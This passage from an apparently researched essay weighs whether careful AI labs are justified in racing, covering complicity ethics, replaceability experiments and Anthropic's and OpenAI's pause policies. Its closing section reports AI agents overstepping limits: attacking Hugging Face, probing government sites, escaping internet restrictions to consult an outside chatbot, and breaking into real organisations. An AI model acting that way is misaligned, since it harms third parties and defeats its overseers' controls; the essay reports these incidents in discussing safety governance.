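Many of those commitments are also easy to escape. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry weaken its standards. GovAI also worries that other companies might use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would reduce *n*, and Anthropic would have helped lower the standard it had raised.

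Laws can make it harder for developers to drop safety practices they have copied from a competitor. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising very little in its framework.

Amodei's September commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access is a more recent test, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment but says that neither company has fully delivered. Both are giving evaluators some access, but they have intellectual property to protect, and full access is expensive and annoying.

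Companies could also raise standards by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other possibilities, including sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law may deter companies even from cooperation that would clearly benefit the public. Imitation has an advantage here because one company can copy another without an agreement.

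### How far Anthropic sped up the field

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was holding back the first Claude. This seemed to show that the race would have started anyway, though later reporting makes that less clear.

OpenAI had considered launching a chat tool alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Daily Sabah reported in 2026 that Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November 2022 and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled thinking, "we got to ship this in two weeks". *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) also describes the sudden order, which confused some employees because GPT-4 was nearly finished and OpenAI planned to release it with a few chatbots early in 2023.

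Anthropic kept its chatbot private to avoid a race, but a rumour about the chatbot helped to start one. A lab can evidently speed up its rivals without releasing anything. The episode fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about a competitor's progress can make a race more dangerous.

The account of Altman's motive comes from four unnamed people, and he may have had other reasons. Even if the account is right, Anthropic brought ChatGPT's release forward by only about four months. TelecomLive's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, which carries the opening of the same report, says only that without the rivalry the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly".

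Those months matter more if every later model also arrived four months sooner, because people will then have four months less to prepare for the most dangerous ones. Amodei thinks extra time was of little use in 2023 but would be very valuable now, so by his own reasoning this would be a real loss. But if investors and chipmakers would have made up the time after a later start, most of the effect has already faded.

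Anthropic's influence after that is harder to estimate. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then spent about three years catching up, so it wasn't setting the pace for most of that period. But a company in second place can still make the leader hurry, and by September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. It can add much more to the race from that position than it did in 2022.

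Anthropic has also accepted some delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from December 2026, reports that Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that on 30 November the company announced it had postponed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into more capable ones.

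Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. But the post accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic has lowered the overall risk remains unproven, because nobody can reliably measure how copied policies and lost months affect risk. The evidence that rivals copied Anthropic mostly concerns promises, which require little of them, whereas ChatGPT actually came out early. The six-week delay could provide better evidence if it led a competitor to postpone its own training run.

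## Does "someone else would do it" excuse taking part?

Building the technology could be wrong even if a careful lab's entry would lower the overall risk, because there may be things people shouldn't do even to stop someone else from doing them worse. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, often using weapons as an example, and economists have since tested what people do when they know they are replaceable.

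### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, can't find a job, and his wife's work is putting a strain on a family with small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples who will push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because that other candidate's zeal alarms him.

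The older chemist is making a small-scale version of the good-actor argument, and his facts are correct in the story. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, easily conclude that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later.

Williams thought George should refuse, but he objected above all to treating the answer as obvious. If only results matter, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions. On this view, George's opposition to the weapons matters only because the work would distress him, and the other chemist's enthusiasm decides how George spends his life. Williams saw this as an attack on George's integrity, meaning his ability to act from his own convictions.

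Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one himself. The villagers are begging Jim to accept, and Williams thought he probably should.

George's situation is closer to an employee's than to a company's. He would take a job that another chemist would otherwise fill, whereas the founders of a new lab add a competitor and speed up the race. George could also slow the research by working slowly, but a lab that did so would soon lose its influence over the others.

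The integrity objection also depends on what a person believes. Amodei wants powerful AI to exist because he expects great benefits from it, so he doesn't betray his convictions by building it carefully. The objection has more force against someone who thinks nobody should be building it yet. Even then, a critic could call the refusal self-indulgent, since George's integrity would be little comfort to the victims if the zealous chemist produced a deadlier weapon.

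### Small contributions and replaceable ones

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. People often confuse the two.

Glover answered the second excuse by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover argued that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. By the same reasoning, a company that adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction can't dismiss it as negligible, since with eight billion people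 alive it amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

If someone else would do it and the result really would be identical, a person who cares only about results has no reason to refuse. But people who use this excuse tend to overlook side effects, such as the influence of one refusal on other people.

Side effects can also favour taking part. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) gives the example of Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary in 2016 opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said that other Western countries would happily fill the gap, with "nothing like the same compunctions". Johnson was claiming that British participation made things better, not just that it made no difference. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often mere excuses.

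### Complicity

Many people think that a person who takes part in a wrong is answerable for it even if it would have happened without her. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz defended a similar principle, that intentional participation matters regardless of how much difference the participant makes.

Firing squads show why someone might reject the excuse that another person would have done it. Any one member can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his shot. If that excuses one member, it excuses all of them, and nobody is to blame for the prisoner's death. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. Falk and colleagues report that he said Enron would simply have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

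However, complicity alone can't settle whether taking part is wrong. Falk and colleagues also mention doctors at Auschwitz who justified choosing which prisoners would die by saying the killing would go on without them. Oskar Schindler also took part in the Nazi system, by running factories with forced labour, but he used his position to save the workers. Unlike the doctors, he did something very different from what a replacement would have done. A lab can therefore answer the charge of complicity only by showing that it behaves differently from the company that would take its place.

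### The excuse in experiments

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, asked participants to choose between money and the life of a healthy mouse. When people decided alone, 45.9% took €10 and let the experimenters gas the mouse. In the market version, sellers and buyers bargained over a sum of money, and a mouse died if they made a deal. In that version, 75.9% were willing to let a mouse die for €10.

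Researchers dispute whether the market made people less moral. Breyer and Weimann, in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013), argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), point out that Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market, and that the difference disappeared when other researchers had participants make both kinds of decision repeatedly.

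The replacement excuse also applied only weakly in this market. Each person could trade at most once, so at least one person in every pair that made a deal could have saved a mouse by refusing.

Falk, Neuber and Szech ran a more direct test with 252 people in Bonn. In the control condition, 124 of them each chose either to have one mouse killed and receive €10, or to spare it and receive nothing. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who chose to kill received €10, and all eight mice died if anyone did. Nobody knew what the others were choosing.

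Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill a mouse, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04). The true effect of being replaceable may be larger, because each person in a group was risking eight mice instead of one.

All of the mice in the groups died, a result Falk and colleagues call striking, mostly because one person choosing to kill was enough for a group's mice to die. If people in groups had been exactly as willing to kill as people deciding alone, more than 99% of groups would still have contained at least one person who chose to kill.

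Falk and colleagues modelled the decision as a bet. A participant gains €10 by killing. By refusing, she saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If she cares about consequences, she therefore kills when:

chance that the other seven refuse × value she puts on the eight mice ≤ €10

Someone who values the mice at €50 would save them if the choice were hers alone. In a group, if she sees only a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse to kill, refusing is worth €5 to her, so she kills. She kills because she expects others to, and if they expect the same of her, they have more reason to kill too.

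The participants' beliefs fit this account. Those who thought their choice was less likely to matter were much more willing to kill. They reported those beliefs just after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify what they had done. But as a group they overestimated the chance that their choice would matter. The median participant put the chance that all seven others would refuse at about 10%, when the actual choices imply about 0.2%.

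If someone knows that another member of her group will kill, she gives up €10 by refusing and saves nothing, so it isn't obvious that she should refuse. Among participants who were certain that their choice wouldn't matter, 17.9% refused anyway. Falk and colleagues estimate that 13.6% of the whole group followed a rule against killing regardless of its effect.

The outcome was nonetheless bad by the participants' own standards. Falk and colleagues estimate that the deaths of eight mice bothered the average person as much as losing about €71, yet people accepted those deaths for €10 at most. If everyone had followed the rule, the average participant would have been better off. The estimate depends on assumptions about how moral concern varies between people, but AI labs face a similar trap if each would prefer that nobody raced.

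A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation for children with cancer. People again behaved more selfishly in groups than alone, and repeating the decision made them more selfish only in groups. When people chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it. If that carries over to AI, the excuse will become much more tempting once one company has visibly gone ahead.

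### Whether a norm defeats the excuse

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studied whether people whose society clearly condemns an act still use the excuse that someone else would do it. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral, but did when no such norm existed. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

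Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm wasn't enough to stop people from attempting harmful trades. In their experimental markets, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. They varied how many units each person could trade and measured how many people attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share was 16% when each person could trade one unit, and 32% when each could trade three units in a market three times the size. It rose to 83% when any single trader could serve the entire market, so that refusing to trade saved no donations.

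Participants still believed that trading was wrong, and on average they rated it about equally inappropriate in all three markets. The result was the same when Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling morals together, so a few unscrupulous traders weren't responsible for it. Participants also traded more when the experimenters led them to expect more trading by others.

In both of these markets and in Falk's groups, people may have traded or killed more simply because refusing achieved less. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the excuse itself. They surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about choices such as whether to take a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey with lower emissions. One group read only the facts, for instance that the flight would leave anyway. Another read the same facts plus a reminder that if they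 didn't take the flight, someone else might.

In the preliminary results, the reminder led people to make more selfish choices, particularly about travel and clothing, and to think such choices were more common and more acceptable. Danzer and Holzmann point out that the excuse is easy to debunk, because lower demand would eventually mean fewer flights. The excuse that an empty seat would go to waste had an even stronger effect.

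Feeling replaceable doesn't automatically lead people to support rules that bind everybody. In another experiment, reported in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, Holzmann (2026) had consumers buy products either alone or in a market with a second consumer who could step in if they held back. Support for a carbon price was five percentage points lower in the shared market if the revenue went into the general state budget, and did not differ between the two settings under the other two ways of using the money.

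AI companies have no settled norm against training more powerful models. The replacement excuse is most tempting when there is no such norm, if Bartling and Özdemir are right. But a norm alone might not help much if Ziegler and colleagues are right. None of these experiments tested the good-actor argument, because participants who went ahead never did less harm than their replacements would have.

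### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Some people leave even though they expect to change nothing. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023), a talk for an audience that included many people working on AI, describes the choices of several Manhattan Project physicists. Only Rotblat left once it was clear that the Nazis wouldn't build a bomb. The head of security at Los Alamos threatened him, and he was falsely accused of meeting Soviet agents.

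Rotblat didn't think his departure would affect the bomb, and it didn't. But he went on to found the Pugwash Conferences, a forum for nuclear arms control. Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev both credited it with helping to reduce the nuclear threat. Rotblat later received the Nobel Peace Prize. Nielsen concludes that moral choices can matter because they can lead to later changes that nobody could have predicted.

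Rotblat's case refutes the claim that a refusal has no effect unless it stops the project, but one case can't show how often refusals have large effects. Nielsen chose him from a famous group, and people know his story largely because of what he achieved afterwards. Others may have turned down weapons work without influencing anyone.

It's also unclear how much his later influence depended on leaving. The first Pugwash conference took place in 1957, more than a decade after he left Los Alamos, and he might have helped found it even if he had stayed. Robert Wilson, another of Nielsen's examples, stayed until the bombings and regretted it, but he also campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Nielsen's examples also show the danger of trusting conscience alone. He thinks Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, were sincerely trying to do the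 right thing and made a terrible mistake.

### Carlsmith's defence of joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is an unusually frank defence of taking part. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years studying the risks of AI at a grant-making organisation and was about to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence with current knowledge.

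He also does not think that better medicine or economic growth justifies the risk at present. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else would otherwise do it. He concedes that people can misuse this justification, for example by reasoning that others will build it anyway and they would like to take part.

Carlsmith's best guess is that Anthropic does more good than harm. Frontier labs can do useful things that outsiders can't easily, such as showing the public how the strongest models misbehave, and he expects this to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. But he is less sure of this than he would like. He doesn't think his decision to work there depends on it, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

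Carlsmith writes in a footnote that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. Her own work can outweigh that, but she has to check the particular case and allow for bias. Even if her work does more good than harm, a moral rule might still forbid it. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whether one does, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are right to be there. This is weak evidence, because admiring someone makes it easy to think well of their job.

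The footnote also raises a problem from decision theory. Labs in a race may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing but all would be better off if none did. If several labs reason in similar ways, one that decides to stop has reason to expect the others to make the same decision. So perhaps each should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow.

Carlsmith answers in another footnote that some developers, judging by their stated views, would keep developing AI whatever anyone else did. Anthropic therefore can't expect them to stop just because it does.

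That answer would be decisive in the mouse experiment, because a single killer doomed all eight mice. The risk from AI probably depends more on how many companies are racing and how close they are. If so, it could be worth it for labs that reason the same way to stop together, even if one or two others continued.

Carlsmith's defence combines two claims about replaceability. He argues that someone else would do the harm Anthropic might do, but that nobody else would do as much of the good, and he considers himself especially well placed to work on Claude's character. Both claims may be true, but together they are suspiciously convenient. Carlsmith recognises part of the problem, saying that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should consider what its current staff would be doing instead.

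A commenter on the essay objected that Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative: opposing the labs, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith supports global restraint, but he argues that people also need to learn how to make AI safe, and that labs are well placed to promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He wrote the essay partly to limit how far others would take his joining Anthropic as an endorsement of it. That reduces one form of complicity, though he will still help build the product.

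### Risking everyone's life without consent

Carlsmith thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. Some critics of the labs go further and say that no company may impose it, whatever its rivals do. On their view, the rule against building a doomsday machine, like the rule against murder, still applies when others break it. Even if several people are planning to murder Bob, nobody else may try to murder him by a method that is slightly less likely to succeed.

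Defenders of the labs reply that the comparison with murder fails. If a would-be murderer holds back, the victim normally lives, but if one lab holds back, others will continue and everyone may die anyway. This reply doesn't fully answer the example, since other people were going to kill Bob too. A better reply is that a murderer intends to kill Bob, whereas a lab isn't trying to kill anybody. Defenders therefore prefer to compare the lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient.

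But a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Doctors may operate without it on an unconscious patient who would presumably agree, but governments could ask the public what it wants. The villagers in Williams's story were begging Jim to accept the captain's offer, while the public has made no comparable request of AI companies.

A strict requirement of consent would forbid too much, since every driver imposes a small risk on strangers, but a double-digit percentage risk of extinction isn't small. Still, if a lab's entry lowered the total risk to everybody, even people who cared only about their own survival would have a reason to want it to enter. They would first have to believe the lab's estimate of the risk, which they are entitled to doubt, especially when the lab stands to profit from entering.

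Some critics defend firm rules on consequentialist grounds, arguing that people are bad at predicting the side effects of breaking rules, so those who stick to them do better in the long run. Defenders of taking part answer that ordinary morality already makes exceptions, such as self-defence, and that rules drawn from experience with murder and theft may not suit a danger nobody has faced before. They propose another exception: if a disaster may happen anyway, a person may add to the risk in one way if she lowers it overall, even after allowing for her own overconfidence. They point out that many people who dislike nuclear weapons don't want their country to disarm alone.

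The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because an arsenal may deter a rival from using its own, while a careful lab's model doesn't stop a careless lab from losing control of a different one. Anyone who believes they have allowed for their own overconfidence can also claim the proposed exception. This makes a firm rule more attractive when the people who decide whether they qualify also stand to profit from the exception.

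Critics also dispute that others would carry on as before. They expect that if a company gave up billions of dollars because its product might kill everyone, the announcement would alarm the public and the staff of rival labs. Defenders doubt that it would change much. Rotblat's case gives some reason to take indirect effects seriously, but one physicist's quiet departure is weak evidence of what would happen if a large company closed.

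If an absolute prohibition depends on what the builder believes, it applies most clearly to those who take the danger seriously. People at a safety-branded lab who put the risk at 10% or more are knowingly risking everyone's life, but developers who sincerely think the risk is negligible are at most negligent. If only those who take the danger seriously obeyed the prohibition, they would leave the field to those who don't. A defender of the prohibition has to accept that outcome, just as George has to accept that the zealous chemist will get the job.

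## What would make a safety-focused lab stop?

Someone can use the good-actor argument to justify founding a lab, training its next model and releasing that model early. If nothing would make the lab stop, the argument doesn't constrain it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both named conditions under which they would stop, some in published policies and others in their leaders' remarks. These conditions differ in who applies them and in whether an outsider could check if they have been met.

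| The company would stop if | Who decides | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| A careful rival is close to building artificial general intelligence first (OpenAI, 2018) | OpenAI | Partly, if the rival publishes its progress |
| Its models outgrow its safeguards (Anthropic, 2023) | Anthropic | Partly, because the policy listed safeguards |
| It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals are demonstrably careful, and it can't yet show that its own model is safe enough (Anthropic, February 2026) | Anthropic | Rarely, because labs keep their progress secret |
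| Rivals at the frontier verifiably stop too (Anthropic, June 2026) | Anthropic and its rivals | Yes, if someone builds a way to verify it |
| It no longer believes anyone can build AI safely (Amodei, November 2026) | Anthropic | No |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

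This promise fits the good-actor argument well. If the goal is for a careful developer to build the technology first, any careful developer should do. But OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's values to be good enough, and the founders of these companies have often distrusted each other. Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic. The clause also gave OpenAI no reason to stop if its own models became too dangerous while it was ahead.

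OpenAI later wrote a Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous its models are. Saunders recalls that the first draft left open whether the company would release a system with the worst rating, "Critical", which covers dangers to humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems rated High or Critical unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and he credits the company with making that commitment. However, the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough, and the internal group reviewing the systems could only advise.

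### Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy addressed the danger from the company's own models by requiring stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

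The early policy contained specific lists and deadlines, so violations could be identified. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and in October 2024 it replaced its prespecified tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger threshold. So the company had gained some discretion before it removed the pause commitment.

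The removal came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

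Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the commitment because it expected a pause to become harmful.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by rewriting the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the policy was never irrevocable and notes that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving a different impression. One LessWrong commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed" until their safeguards were ready. The commenter conceded that this didn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it odd to read it as excusing any developer whose rivals weren't delaying.

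If Karnofsky is right, the old commitment was weaker than many people thought, but it still had some force. To continue without the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to publicly withdraw a promise when doing so would look worst. Under the new policy, it can continue in a close race without withdrawing anything.

Money may also explain the change. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it removed it, less than two weeks after raising $30 billion. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates can't show that it did. A pause had become far more expensive, but competition had also intensified, so either could explain the decision.

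### Stopping only with a clear lead

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July. Under the policy, Anthropic will delay development and release if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

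Anthropic similarly promises to delay until it is at least as careful as its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own model.

That leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the good-actor argument describes. The lead condition may also apply very rarely. Amodei says leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

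It is also hard to tell whether a model is highly capable. One test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that this second test isn't met if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

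METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since studied Anthropic from the inside. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Tech Trenches reports. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimated speed-up is close to the doubling in the policy. But well-specified tasks make up only part of a model's overall capability, and nobody can measure today whether progress will accelerate further, so people at Anthropic could reasonably disagree about whether the company has reached the threshold.

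Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the argument for going ahead rests largely on the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors, must also approve the assessment. In that case, Anthropic must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

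These rules make the replacement excuse harder to use casually, because someone has to write the excuse down and others have to accept it. But they don't give outsiders a veto. Anthropic must get an outside review if its report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but their review may arrive after the board has decided. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

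In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers it appropriate, but a company with no policy has the same freedom.

### Why flexibility may be better, and why it may not

A strict pause rule could increase overall risk. If the careful lab stops and its rivals don't, it becomes less likely to reach the most dangerous models first, and it loses influence over everyone else. These effects may outweigh any benefit from slowing the race.

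Strict rules can also discourage honesty. As GovAI explains, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this possibility was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Bias could easily have affected the conclusion, though this doesn't show that it did.

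A more flexible policy makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. But if people at Anthropic can't be relied on to recognise that a model has crossed a threshold when that would mean a pause, it isn't clear why they should be relied on to decide whether a pause is worthwhile. They now also have to judge how far ahead they are and how careful their competitors are, and either judgement could be made in a way that lets them continue.

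Carlsmith conceded the financial part of this problem after a reader urged him to refuse shares in Anthropic. He wrote that staff who choose safety over commercial success will lose money, and could lose a great deal if the company drops out of the race. Leaders own the most shares and have the most influence. He decided to accept his shares for now, partly so he could donate more, and to reconsider later. An Anthropic employee replied that his own shares hardly affected his judgment, because he never thought about them when arguing for costly safety measures. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

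The obvious remedy is to let outsiders decide when a lab should stop. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, but wants them to do this for every relevant developer, so that obeying them wouldn't put any one developer at a competitive disadvantage. But a single company could let outsiders decide whether it had met its own stopping condition without waiting for its rivals to do the same, even if that condition took competition into account.

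### Stopping if everyone else does

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It planned to study how to make a pause credible. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic thought that a lab pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would fall behind while others continued. Anthropic therefore proposed that well-resourced labs in several countries pause under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had.

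With verification, outsiders could check this condition more easily than any other, but it may never be met. Tech Trenches calls it a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one competitor will always refuse. But a law or treaty could leave competitors no choice, and it would be easier to negotiate if companies had already said they would accept it. Until one exists, the pledge doesn't restrain Anthropic.

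OpenAI argued instead that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. This also moves the decision away from the company's shareholders, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI should do while governments have no such rules.

### No line in the sand

Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky in an interview what capabilities would make Anthropic halt. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said that no capability threshold would decide it. If he were running a lab and had a strong case that its AI wasn't trying to take over the world, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable the AI was. If the AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in it and would turn to safety research.

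The difficult cases are those where an AI might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody is sure. Here Karnofsky would ask his policy team and people who knew other companies what a pause could accomplish. He would favour pausing if announcing that the technology wasn't safe would lead governments to regulate or competitors to stop, but not if people would just laugh at the company and continue the race.

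This is sensible if only results matter, but it makes the lab's decision to stop depend on a political forecast as well as on the danger. A lab that expects others to ignore its warning will keep building. If several labs expect that of each other, all of them will keep building, even if each would have stopped had it expected the others to listen.

Amodei's condition, mentioned earlier, is simpler. If Anthropic ever ceased to believe that it is possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". As stated, this doesn't depend on what competitors do. But the belief that would have to change is very general. Someone could think that Anthropic's next model is quite dangerous, and that its current methods won't work on the one after, while still believing that safe AI is possible in principle.

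As Mowshowitz objected, Amodei hasn't explained how he would discover that he was wrong. A convincing answer would name the evidence in advance. For example, Anthropic could say that it would stop if its models repeatedly hid their goals from its best detection methods. It could also let outside evaluators run the tests. People would still argue about borderline results, but they would know what to look for.

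Risk reports and tests don't automatically fill this gap, because a company can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. Mowshowitz says that labs often reveal embarrassing or very alarming things in their reports, but he thinks a company could game them. He also worries that required tests and audits would lack enforcement.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. This was the slowdown most clearly tied to a danger level that the company had defined beforehand.

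OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it announced a much broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed the broader pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

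It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike the earlier pauses, this decision followed a failed test and kept a finished product off the market.

In August, Anthropic carried out its first slowdown of this kind, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were "a good first step". But he wanted all the leading companies to adopt predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of making ad hoc decisions.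 He also wanted them to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model from November to January was different. Amodei said no security incident or specific concern had prompted it. He said the company needed time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

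Moving staff is some evidence that the company is using the time as Adler wanted. But Anthropic alone will decide when it has made enough progress. Tech Trenches notes that five weeks before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, Anthropic's prospectus had listed it among the risks to investors.

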